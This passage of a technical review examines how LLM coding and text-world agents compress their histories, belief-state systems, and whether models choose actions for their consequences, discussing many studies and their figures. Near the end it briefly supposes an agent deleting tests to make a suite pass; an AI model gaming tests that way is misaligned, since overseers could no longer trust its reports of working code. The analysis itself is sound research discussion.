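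Tirmazi and colleagues model this problem with a compaction algorithm that has to write its summary before it knows what question will follow. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error is as long as the shortest message in a matching communication problem. In that problem, one party knows the data, the other knows the question, and only the first can send a message. Existing lower bounds on the length of such messages therefore apply to every method of compaction, however good the model that writes the summary. They also show that, for some sets of questions, a harness that only keeps or deletes whole items needs more space than one that can write new text.

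A summary can also preserve the right decision but lose the reason for it. After "A", "A", "B", the note "the bug is in A" leads to the same patch as the tally. But if the next two readings are both "B", the belief in A should fall to 0.2. An agent that treats its note as certain can't make this update, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse version of this error, in which an agent stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts, stops using the service, and so never finds out that the fault was temporary.

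Liao and colleagues propose storing several candidate explanations, each with a number between 0 and 1. Evidence for a candidate raises its number from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence, up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a rival lowers it to 0.25. They note that these numbers are not posterior probabilities. The rule keeps rival explanations in memory, but it doesn't weigh the evidence as Bayesian updating would. Taken literally, it would store 0.25 for A after "A", "A", "B", although the correct belief is 0.8.

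### Summaries that lose a little

Few real summaries will meet the two conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an approximate information state, which may be wrong about the expected reward by up to $\varepsilon$ and about the probabilities of the next summary by up to $\delta$. If an attempt lasts $T$ turns, its total score lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the probability of any event, their result implies

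$$\text{lost performance} \le 2T\varepsilon + 2(T-1)\delta$$

for an agent that plans optimally with the summary.

The last reading alone is a very poor approximation. A patch to module B succeeds with probability 0.2 after the readings "A", "A", "B", and with probability 0.98 after "B", "B", "B". An agent that sees only the final "B" has to use the same estimate in both cases, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.39.

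The guarantee is weak even for good summaries. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the upper limit on lost performance over 50 turns is 0.98, so a developer learns almost nothing from it. The limit falls to about 0.1 only when $\delta$ is 0.001. This is the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller. The result also covers planning with an explicit model of how summaries change, which a coding agent doesn't normally have. It is more useful for deciding what a summary should preserve than for predicting an agent's success rate.

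### Sufficient for the task or for the model

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) defines a summary as sufficient if a fixed model performs as well with it as with the full history. Developers can test this without knowing any probabilities. The ideal is the shortest sufficient summary.

Their summaries follow the same kind of recursion as an agent state. An ordinary Python program takes the last summary, the last action and the new observation, and returns the next summary. They require the program to be deterministic because a random error would carry over into every later summary once the original text was gone. Another language model proposes changes to the program, and the search keeps versions that shorten the input without lowering the success rate too much.

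Chittepu and colleagues rank three possible criteria. Let $J_{\text{full}}$ be the model's success rate with the full history and $J_\phi$ its success rate with the summary. Let $B$ be the expected difference between the two agents' action probabilities, added up over all turns. Then

$$J_{\text{full}} - J_\phi \;\le\; |J_{\text{full}} - J_\phi| \;\le\; B$$

A test for the same behaviour requires $B$ to be small, a test for the same performance limits the middle term, and a test for no worse performance limits only the left-hand term. A summary that passes a stricter test also passes the weaker ones at the same tolerance, so the weakest test permits the shortest summaries.

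Suppose the model follows the last of three readings when it sees the full log but follows the majority when it sees a tally. Replacing the log with the tally raises its success rate from 0.8 to 0.896. The loss in success rate is therefore −0.096, and the absolute difference is 0.096. The agent with the log and the agent with the tally patch different modules in 16% of attempts, so the third quantity, disagreement, is 0.16. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tally fails the tests for the same behaviour and the same performance, even though it made the agent better. It passes the test for no worse performance, which is the one Chittepu and colleagues use.

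A summary can meet this definition by keeping only what a particular model uses, even if the task requires more, so it may not be an information state. For a model that always patches A, an empty summary is sufficient because the model ignores the readings. If the developer later switches to a model that can use the readings, the empty summary will limit its performance. The test also depends on the tasks in the evaluation, and a summary that loses something important once in a thousand attempts could easily pass.

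### Whether the full history is always enough

Subramanian and colleagues list the full history as a trivial information state, and Chittepu and colleagues call it sufficient "by construction". An agent with the full history can compute any summary of it and act on that summary, so the best policy based on the history can't be worse than the best policy based on a summary.

This claim is about the best possible policy, which extra text can't make worse. A given model may be far from that policy, and could do better with a short summary than with the transcript. Tirmazi and colleagues cite reports of "context rot", a decline in reasoning quality as the input grows, and a finding that models are less accurate when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long context. If these findings hold, a model can perform poorly with a transcript that contains everything it needs.

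*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) identifies another difference between language models and ideal reasoners. The readings "A", "A", "B" and "B", "A", "A" support the same belief, so an agent that acts on its belief must treat them alike. A language model responds to the text, so it may patch a different module for each order. Writing out more reasoning doesn't remove its dependence on the text, because the reasoning only adds to the text.

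Their remedy is a separate program that computes the belief and gives the model only the result. In the debugging example, the model would receive a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, but no readings. This deals with lost readings and with sensitivity to their order, but the program needs a correct list of states and all the relevant probabilities. If the list leaves out a state, the model will not have the raw output that might have raised doubts about the list.

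Chattopadhayay and Halder also say that the combined system inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory. The theory guarantees that some policy based on the belief is optimal, but not that the model follows that policy. A model could act on the belief alone and still choose badly, for example by always patching the less likely module.

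## What experiments with shortened and summarised contexts show

Experimenters can test whether an agent needs its full history by giving the same model a shorter context and comparing success rates. If success falls, the shorter context probably lacks something the model was using. If success rises, the model already had the information it needed but was using it badly. If success doesn't change, the missing text may have been irrelevant, or the harm and benefit of removing it may have cancelled out.

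Shortening a context changes both its length and its contents, so comparing contexts of equal length also helps. Suppose the debugging agent has run the diagnostic ten times. A tally of all ten readings is about as long as the last two readings written out. But the agent patches the right module with probability 0.98 when given the tally and only 0.8 when given the last two readings.

### Programs that maintain a small state

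Chittepu and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison with their Python programs, which update a summary after every turn. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna in two text worlds, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school experiments). They searched for a separate program for each of ten families of tasks. The search maximised

$$J(\phi) - \lambda\, T(\phi), \qquad \lambda = 0.0005$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the success rate with program $\phi$ and $T(\phi)$ is the average number of tokens the model reads per call. A program also had to keep at least 90% of the success rate with the full history. Within that limit, saving 100 tokens counted for as much as five points of success, so the search could accept a small loss in exchange for a much shorter state.

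On 254 new tasks, with three runs of each, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the programs and 80.2% with its full history. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 percentage points, so an average loss of more than about two points is unlikely, though individual families could lose more. The programs cut the model's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld.

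The last column of the table is for an agent that saw only its most recent steps, cut to about the length of the program's state.

| Tasks | Tokens per call, full history | Tokens per call, program | Success, full history | Success, program | Success, recent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 281 | 82 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% |
| Heat and place an object | 555 | 172 | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% |
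| Place two objects | 430 | 402 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% |
| Genetics | 401 | 247 | 69.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| All ten families | | | 80.2% | 81.9% | 71.9% |

At equal length, the programs scored 10 points higher than the recent steps (95% interval 5.9 to 13.9), so the recent steps must have left out facts that the agent needed and the programs kept.

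The pattern was different on the genetics tasks, where the agent did as well with the recent steps as with the program, and better with either than with the full history. This would be expected if the model had the relevant facts and old text interfered. But there were only 12 genetics tasks, so the gap was two tasks per run. Results on so few tasks vary a lot. On a family of tasks about forces, the same agent with its full history scored 42%, 92% and 58% in three runs.

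The program for picking up and placing an object has 278 lines of code, and its state has up to 11 fields. The state records where the agent is, what it is holding, which cupboards and drawers it has searched, which ones remain, and which phase of the task it has reached. When the agent finds the target, the program changes the phase from "search" to "pickup" and empties the list of places still to search. The state does not record other objects that the agent saw on the way. It can therefore be sufficient for the original request but not for a later one, because the agent might have to search the room again if the user then asked for a different object.

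In another test, Chittepu and colleagues let the programs run as usual but hid one kind of field from the model at a time. This isolates the effect of the missing information, because the rest of the context stays the same. Success fell by 36 points when they hid the fields that track progress, by 29 when they hid the record of places already searched, and by 5 when they hid the current location. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the prompt already states it.

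On tasks that involved cleaning an object, hiding the notes on which objects were already clean lowered success from 73% to 4%. The agent found the right object and then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. The model had never mentioned these notes in its reasoning, so a developer who deleted whatever it didn't mention would have removed them.

Summaries written by a language model did worse in ALFWorld. In a single run, the reported rates work out to 154 successes in 202 tasks with summaries, 171 with the full history and 170 with the programs. Chittepu and colleagues also report results for ACON, a method that learns instructions for writing summaries, but its ALFWorld scores don't fit the stated number of tasks. For example, it scored 25% on a family with 27 test tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 27 gives 25%.

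All these contexts are tiny, with full histories averaging between 260 and 561 tokens per call, less than many single files in a code repository. A navigation task called BabyAI was a longer test, with up to 576 steps. The full history grew to 27,500 tokens, while the program's state stayed at about 250. The program calculated the agent's position from its moves and recorded where the target was last seen. Success rates with and without the program did not differ significantly ($p = 0.18$), but with only 50 test episodes, even a ten-point gap could have gone undetected.

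### Masking and summaries on software tasks

Coding agents have much longer histories, and most of the text comes from tools. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. They compared three ways of handling this output on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

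The first was to keep everything. The second was masking, which replaces old tool output with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and commands. If $o_i$ is the output from turn $i$ and the agent is now at turn $t$, the model sees

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} \text{placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - 10 \\ o_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the third, a language model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten turns unchanged. Each table cell shows the percentage of issues solved and the average cost per attempt.

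| Model | Full history | Masking | Model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

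Masking and summarising each cut the price by 41% to 57% for every model except Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose attempts were short. Neither method significantly lowered the solve rate in four of the five rows of Lindenbauer and colleagues' table. In the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. The table marks both losses as significant, although the paper concludes that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate. The shorter contexts probably left out something this model had been using.

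Masking old tool output removes less information than it appears to, which helps explain why an agent can lose most of that output and do just as well. Ten turns after the debugging agent has read "A", the reading is gone, but the model's comment that the diagnostic points to module A is still in the context. The agent can also take one more turn to reopen a masked file, so the file's contents remain available to it, unlike facts about the environment that it cannot observe.

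Summaries also made attempts longer with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 52 turns per attempt with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. A summary that lists what the agent has tried, but not how badly it went, could have this effect. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7% of the total cost.

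### Systems that replace the history with a belief

Several recent systems give the model an explicit "belief" about its situation instead of the raw history. Of the four systems below, only the Belief-State Engine computes a probability distribution over hidden states.

In PABU, the belief is a short text containing the current stage of the task and selected actions and observations. Jiang and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model completed 81.0% of tasks in eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method. The 23.9% improvement they report is relative; the absolute difference is 15.6 percentage points.

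But they also changed the training data. Another language model marked the actions that advanced each task, and during training they replaced the rest with actions that did advance it. An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld tests these changes separately.

| Training actions | What the model sees | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original actions | Full history | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
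| Only actions that advance the task | Full history | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Other actions replaced | Full history | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
| Other actions replaced | Text belief | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

The last two rows give the fair comparison, and there the belief adds 5.5 points. The other 36 of the 41.5 points gained come from the changes to the training actions. The belief also halved the input, though the model wrote 72% more text to keep the belief up to date. Since the full history contains everything in the belief, the 5.5-point gain is modest evidence that the smaller model had useful information but did not use it.

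The Belief-State Engine calculates a correct belief by Bayes' rule and shows the model only that belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested it with GPT-4o on the tiger problem, comparing it with an agent that saw only the latest observation and one that kept a belief in its own words. Both of the other agents opened a door after a single reading in every episode, which loses 6.5 on average with the original rewards. The agent with the computed belief listened 1.45 times on average before choosing a door. It was right in 38 of 40 episodes, compared with 32 for each of the others.

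This evidence is weaker than it looks. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that only the new agent's 95% interval for average return excludes zero, but the interval they give runs from −4.41 to 8.24. When they ran the same configuration again for 25 episodes, it succeeded in 21 and had an average return of −9.23. The recorded belief of the agent that kept its belief in words was exactly 50–50 throughout, but the scoring program also assigns 50–50 to text it can't read as probabilities. So the experiment provides little evidence about whether a good verbal belief would be enough.

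On a larger task, the agent had to find weaknesses in a network of six machines, which gives 64 possible hidden states. The agent with the verbal belief had the highest average return, but the three agents' averages were too close to tell apart. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test an agent with its full history but did not do so, so their results can't show whether a computed belief is better than a transcript.

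Belief Memory stores rival explanations with confidence scores that need not add up to 1. Liao and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld with Qwen3-Next-80B, giving the agent a store of past experience. The agent completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best other memory system and 22.4% for an agent without memory. The latter saw only its current observation, and the comparison did not include an agent that saw its full history. The 59.9% came from a version with half the stored experience. With all of it, the agent averaged 58.7% and did slightly worse than the best other memory system in unfamiliar rooms.

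In a further test, Liao and colleagues replaced the scored explanations with single fixed conclusions, and success fell to 28.7%. The loss of alternatives may not explain the whole drop, because four of the six rival memory systems, which Liao and colleagues also class as storing fixed conclusions, reached 34% to 54%. They tested the benefit of keeping alternatives more directly by planting false conclusions in the memory. Belief Memory corrected these nearly twice as often as a memory with fixed conclusions did, as one would expect if keeping alternatives helps.

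*NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) uses a knowledge graph as the belief. The graph consists of short statements about objects and their relations, which the agent updates after each observation by adding new ones and removing outdated ones. The graph describes one version of the world and gives no probabilities. When simple reactions keep failing, the agent simulates several possible futures, but every simulation starts from a copy of the same graph. In the debugging example, a Bayesian planner would start 80% of its simulations with the bug in A and 20% with the bug in B. Copies of one graph can't represent that split, so the simulations cover uncertainty about what will happen next but not about what is true now.

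### Whether length does harm by itself

An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to a task and leaving everything else unchanged. The comparisons above don't isolate it, because the shorter contexts also differ in content, but they do put some limits on how much harm length can have done.

SWE-agent accumulates about 30,000 tokens in its first 21 turns, and its attempts often run much longer. If that much text seriously impaired the model, removing most of it should have produced clear gains. Lindenbauer and colleagues found higher solve rates after masking in three of the five rows, which they connect with models' difficulty using facts from the middle of a long context. But the gains were between 1.4 and 2.8 points, well within the range of chance. The benefit of shortening the context could still be larger, because masking may also have removed useful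 facts.

The newer GPT-5.6 Luna did not do measurably better with short states in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld either. Full histories in those tasks were a few hundred tokens long, so there was little to remove. The BabyAI task is more informative because its histories could reach 27,500 tokens, but 50 episodes are too few for a firm conclusion. Today's long coding runs can have histories many times that size, and these experiments provide little evidence about them.

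Shortening the context has a much clearer effect on price. When every call includes the whole history, the total amount of text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 turns and about 5 million over 100. Developers therefore have a good reason to shorten the context even if the model can use all of it.

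### Sufficient summaries as a guide to design

A designer can treat compaction as a storage problem and decide how many tokens or turns to keep, or can aim for a sufficient summary, which keeps the facts that later decisions depend on. The second approach worked better in the text worlds, where the learned programs beat recent text of the same length by 10 points. But on software tasks, masking, a simple storage rule, did about as well as summaries meant to select what mattered.

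Masking shows one weakness of storage rules. A window of ten turns worked best in SWE-agent but drastically reduced performance in another coding agent, OpenHands. Performance recovered with a window of 58 turns. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest a likely explanation. SWE-agent deletes failed commands with syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands can contain much less useful information. A rule that specified which facts to keep would not depend on how many failed commands lie between them.

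Which parts of the context an agent needs depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues removed different parts of the context in training and testing. In the word game Wordle, the agent needed its earlier guesses and the feedback on them, which together determine which words are still possible. In a crafting game with fixed recipes, it needed earlier observations but could do without its past actions. In ALFWorld, past actions mattered more than past observations. We would expect these differences from the conditions for a sufficient summary, and they mean that no fixed order of deletion would suit all three tasks.

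The search for state programs sometimes found nothing better than a window. For placing two objects and for the tasks about forces, it returned programs of 10 and 18 lines that keep the last 40 steps. Attempts at the forces tasks never lasted more than 40 steps, so the summary there was the full history in a different format.

Chittepu and colleagues tested whether a state that is sufficient for one model also suits another by giving the ALFWorld programs, unchanged, to Qwen-3.5-397B. It scored 1.5 points lower than with its full history (95% interval −5.9 to +2.5). The programs therefore seem to have captured mostly what the tasks require. However, on tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, success fell from 95% to 84%, a difference of two tasks out of 19.

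Finding such programs took 5,948 practice attempts across the ten families, and the first program met the requirements in only two of them. That effort is reasonable when thousands of similar tasks follow and software can check each result. But a coding agent may see a given kind of bug only once, and nobody knows in advance which fields its state should have, so combining masking with summarising may be more practical. Lindenbauer and colleagues masked old tool output first, then summarised the oldest 43 turns once 53 had built up. The summariser could read the unmasked text. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this was 7% cheaper than masking alone and 11% cheaper than summaries alone. It also raised the solve rate by 2.6 points, which is little more than one task.

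## Whether the model chooses actions for their consequences

A coding agent has a policy in the formal sense, and so does a thermostat. But people who call a coding agent a decision-maker often also mean that it chooses actions for their consequences, for example that it runs a diagnostic because the result will help it patch the right module.

### Weak and strong readings of "policy"

A model has a policy in the weak sense if each input makes some outputs more probable than others. This is true of anything that maps inputs to outputs, including a table of random numbers. A model has a policy in the strong sense if it chooses actions because of their expected results. If those results changed, and the model had evidence of the change, its choice would change to match.

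You can't tell whether an agent chooses actions for their consequences or out of habit by watching it in a single environment. Suppose a bug is in one of two modules. One debugging agent works out that patching the module named by the diagnostic succeeds with probability 0.8, while another patches whichever module appeared in the latest output, and both succeed equally often. Both then read in the documentation that a new version of the diagnostic names the module *without* the bug, still with an accuracy of 0.8. The agent that considers results now patches the other module and succeeds as often as before, while the agent with the habit succeeds with probability 0.2.

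Rewards in training may have produced that habit, so in one sense the agent has the habit because of its results. But the strong reading requires expected results to affect the choice when the model runs.

### The case against the strong reading

The case against rests on three premises.

1. Developers first trained the model to predict text, so it writes what would probably come next, which may not be what would work best.
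2. Nothing computes a reward when the model runs, so the model has nothing to maximise.
3. The model's conduct changes with the wording of its input, even when the consequences of each action stay the same.

The forum post *Simulators* (janus, 2022) argues that a model trained to predict can imitate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limit. To predict a weak chess player well, for instance, a model has to choose weak moves. Skill at prediction is therefore no evidence that a model is trying to achieve anything. However, much of the text that models learn from records people choosing actions for their results. To predict a competent programmer's next edit, a model may have to work out which edit would fix the bug. So a model trained on prediction may still calculate consequences, but they affect its choices only where the imitated writer would have cared about them.

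The premise about reward is true but proves little. The small machine that Kaelbling and colleagues derived for the tiger problem only counts noises and never computes a reward, although they calculated rewards to decide what it should do after each count.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, give the most weight to the sensitivity to wording. They argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, and list four "pathologies" that these agents inherit from the model. The model keeps no state between calls, it samples its outputs at random, small changes in wording can have large effects, and everything it receives or does passes through language. Perrier and Bennett conclude that it is hard to say where such an agent begins and ends, or whether two runs involve the same agent. Memory files and tools help, but the model takes in a memory file as more text,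 so the original problems remain.

Most of this doesn't count against the strong reading. The context can supply the memory that the model lacks, a policy can be random, and a medium that loses detail is an ordinary case of partial observability. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. If a paraphrase of the same task makes the agent patch a different module, something other than expected results must have determined the choice. But this is a matter of degree, because an agent might be swayed by wording in one choice out of twenty and by expected results in the rest.

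People are inconsistent too, but Perrier and Bennett reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, whereas a language-model agent depends on its description. This reply concerns identity, and an agent could be a different character in every run and still choose each patch for its likely result. Perrier and Bennett also accept that how far these properties undermine agency is largely an empirical question.

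### The model as a role-player

On a related view, the goals belong to a character that the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that a dialogue agent acts out the part that its prompt and the conversation so far suggest. The paper adds that the agent keeps open a range of characters consistent with the text and narrows it as it writes, rather than settling on one in advance.

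They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object and then puts yes-or-no questions to it. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The model only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. This would not happen if it had chosen an object at the start. (It could commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden note.)

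On this view, a coding agent that seems to want the test to pass is a model predicting what a character with that aim would do. Shanahan and colleagues write that a dialogue agent acts but "doesn't act *for itself*". *Simulators* similarly separates the policy (the trained network) from the agents that appear in its output. The network would continue the story of a character with the opposite goal just as readily. A commenter on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* points out that *Simulators* even avoids calling the network a role-player, because that suggests there is someone playing the role.

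If a model only predicts how its context will continue, an agent built on it should write careless code when the context reads like the work of a careless programmer, even if it could do better. This is one way errors can lead to more errors.

But Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, and say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects the metaphor. *Simulators* relies on the same limit when it argues that the network has no direct incentive to control its own prompt because it never generates text during predictive training. During reinforcement learning, an agent does generate text, its commands determine the tool results it reads next, and it receives a reward at the end.

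The difference between playing an agent and being one also matters less once the model has tools. Shanahan and colleagues note that a user tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the model was only playing a part. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing the policy of the character it is playing, whether the goals belong to the model or only to the character.

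### What training on results selects for

Defenders of the strong reading can reply that reinforcement learning on agent tasks selects actions for their consequences. The simplest version trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. If $Q^\pi(h,a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$ at history $h$, and $V^\pi(h)$ is the average chance of success from $h$, Bayes' rule gives the new policy:

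$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q^\pi(h,a)}{V^\pi(h)}$$

An action becomes more probable only if it leads to success more often than average. That is why the debugging agent learned to follow its readings by imitating its own successes. Assigning credit to individual turns can make this selection less noisy, but actions are still selected for their results.

This answers the objection that the model only predicts text, but it doesn't establish the strong reading, because the formula contains only success rates. A habit of patching the module named in the diagnostic and a calculation that leads to the same patch have the same success rate, so training strengthens both equally. Training would favour the calculation only if the habit failed on some tasks, for example those where the diagnostic named the healthy module.

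Another reply is that the decision problem is well posed whatever the solver does. Every policy also has a value $V^\pi$, however the system produces that policy, so comparing two harnesses on the same tasks requires only the weak reading.

Whether a model chooses actions for their consequences matters for predicting its behaviour in untested conditions. Suppose an agent has always made tests pass by fixing code, and then gains permission to delete tests. We should expect it to consider deletion if it chooses whatever will make the test suite pass, but not if it has only learned a habit of editing source files.

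### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A model that acts by predicting what an expert would do can make an error that an ideal decision-maker never makes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The demonstrators know where the prize is, so they always open the right box. A model learns from records of which box they opened and what they found, but the records leave out what they knew.

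The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so half the demonstrators open box 1, and the model does so with probability 0.5. Suppose it opens box 1. If it treats this choice as it would a demonstrator's, its belief that the prize is in box 1 becomes

$$\Pr(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$$

The model is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been equally certain after opening box 2. But it chose without knowing anything, so its choice says nothing about the prize. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action set from outside, which the notation writes as $\text{do}(\cdot)$:

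$$\Pr(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{do}(\text{open 1})) = 0.5$$

For an unknown fact $\theta$, an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two rules are

$$\Pr(\theta \mid a, o) \propto \Pr(\theta)\,\Pr(a \mid \theta)\,\Pr(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\Pr(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto \Pr(\theta)\,\Pr(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The mistaken rule has an extra term, $\Pr(a \mid \theta)$, for how likely a demonstrator would have been to choose $a$. The belief update in a POMDP has no such term, because a POMDP treats actions as inputs from outside its model of the world. The POMDP update is therefore the correct standard here, and a system built by predicting demonstrators can fail to meet it.

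If an imitator treats its own choices as a demonstrator's, the error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator plays a machine and wins nothing, the loss should divide by three the odds that this machine, rather than any particular other one, is the best. But if the imitator counts its own choice as the demonstrator's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss.

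With this rule, the imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of twenty plays each. In one of those two runs, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times in total. When it treated its choices as interventions, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

A coding agent could make the same mistake with a sentence it has written. Suppose programmers who write "the bug is in A" are right 90% of the time, because they have seen evidence that isn't in the transcript. The agent writes the sentence as a guess, then runs the diagnostic, which prints "B". Since the sentence was only a guess, the agent's belief in A should now be 0.2. If it treats its guess as a programmer's statement, its belief is 0.69, so it patches A, which is the wrong module with probability 0.8. The agent would need to see a second "B" before its belief fell below one half.

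This is most likely to matter when the agent gets little feedback. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if observations reveal most of what the demonstrators knew, as repeated diagnostic runs would here. Sometimes an agent's action is real evidence, because it determines the fact in question. For example, an agent that has just saved a file in a folder should conclude that the file is there.

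### Training on the model's own actions

More demonstrations don't prevent self-delusion, because none of them records the hidden fact that the demonstrator knew. Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model choose its own action and having an informed demonstrator show what the right action would have been. Training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action, but the attempt continues from the model's action. The model then learns not to treat its own past actions as evidence about the hidden fact. The demonstrator must be available during training, and a fixed set of recordings can't replace them.

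Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that training on the model's own attempts can reduce the problem without an expert. They used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and only the demonstrators knew the settings of the other five, which changed between games. After setting the last switches, a small network trained on the demonstrations tended to predict that the lock would open, even though it was guessing.

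They then trained the network on its own games, marking the unsuccessful ones as failures. Their measure of delusion compares the predicted chance of opening the lock with the true chance, and zero means no delusion. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the network's success rate hardly changed, rising only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training taught the network to recognise that it might be wrong, but not how to find the missing settings.

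Douglas and colleagues identify a similar error about the future, called predictor-policy incoherence. A player makes three choices between a diamond and a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model trained on players who choose at random then imitates the winners. It starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because random players who start with one usually choose a heart later. But if the model did start with a diamond, it would always choose two more, because every winner who started that way did. In the same way, a coding agent might avoid a worthwhile series of diagnostics because most programmers who began one gave up halfway.

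Repeated training on the model's own successes corrects this. A first diamond now always leads to success and a first heart leads to success half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability of a first diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such training converges to an optimal policy in any finite MDP with a fixed number of steps and a win-or-lose reward, if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

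The experiment on noughts and crosses gives the theory less support. A small network's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 over two rounds of training on its own games against a random opponent. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit.

Reinforcement learning on agent tasks also trains a model on the results of its own actions, so it should reduce both errors, at least on similar tasks. Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work.

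### Values that a model represents but does not use

While the studies of self-delusion start from how a model learned, *Represented but Not Used* looks inside trained models for representations of their actions' expected results. The paper tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B (7, 32 and 20 billion parameters respectively) on two tasks. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid with obstacles within 24 steps. It saw only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt included a map of everything it had seen so far. In the second, the agent shopped in WebShop for at most 15 steps and received a final reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matched the request.

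The researchers used probes, which are simple linear formulas trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes. They took the activations from just before the model wrote anything. In the grid, the target value of a move was

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

where $d(s_a,g)$ is the length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal on the map so far, with unseen cells counted as free. WebShop has no such formula, so they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. The WebShop probe had to say which of two clicks had the higher average. It did not cover searches.

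The table shows each model's performance, the share of attempts that contained a loop (two alternating actions, such as left, right, left, right), and the share of decisions in which the model preferred a worse action even though the probe identified the better one.

| Task and model | Performance | Attempts with a loop | Model wrong, probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% success | 81.2% | 58.3% |
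| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% success | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% success | 41.6% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.509 reward | 8.9% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.250 reward | 36.3% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.293 reward | 29.4% | 39.8% |

The opposite mismatch, with the model right and the probe wrong, was much rarer, at 0.1% to 1.8% of decisions in the grid and 8.3% to 12.7% in WebShop. The paper calls the gap between decoded values and choices "value-policy dissociation."

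The probe was right in at least about 98% of decisions, so nearly all of the models' mistakes had to fall in the last column of the grid. This made the contrast between the two kinds of mismatch almost inevitable. The important findings are that the models made so many mistakes and that their activations contained enough information to avoid them.

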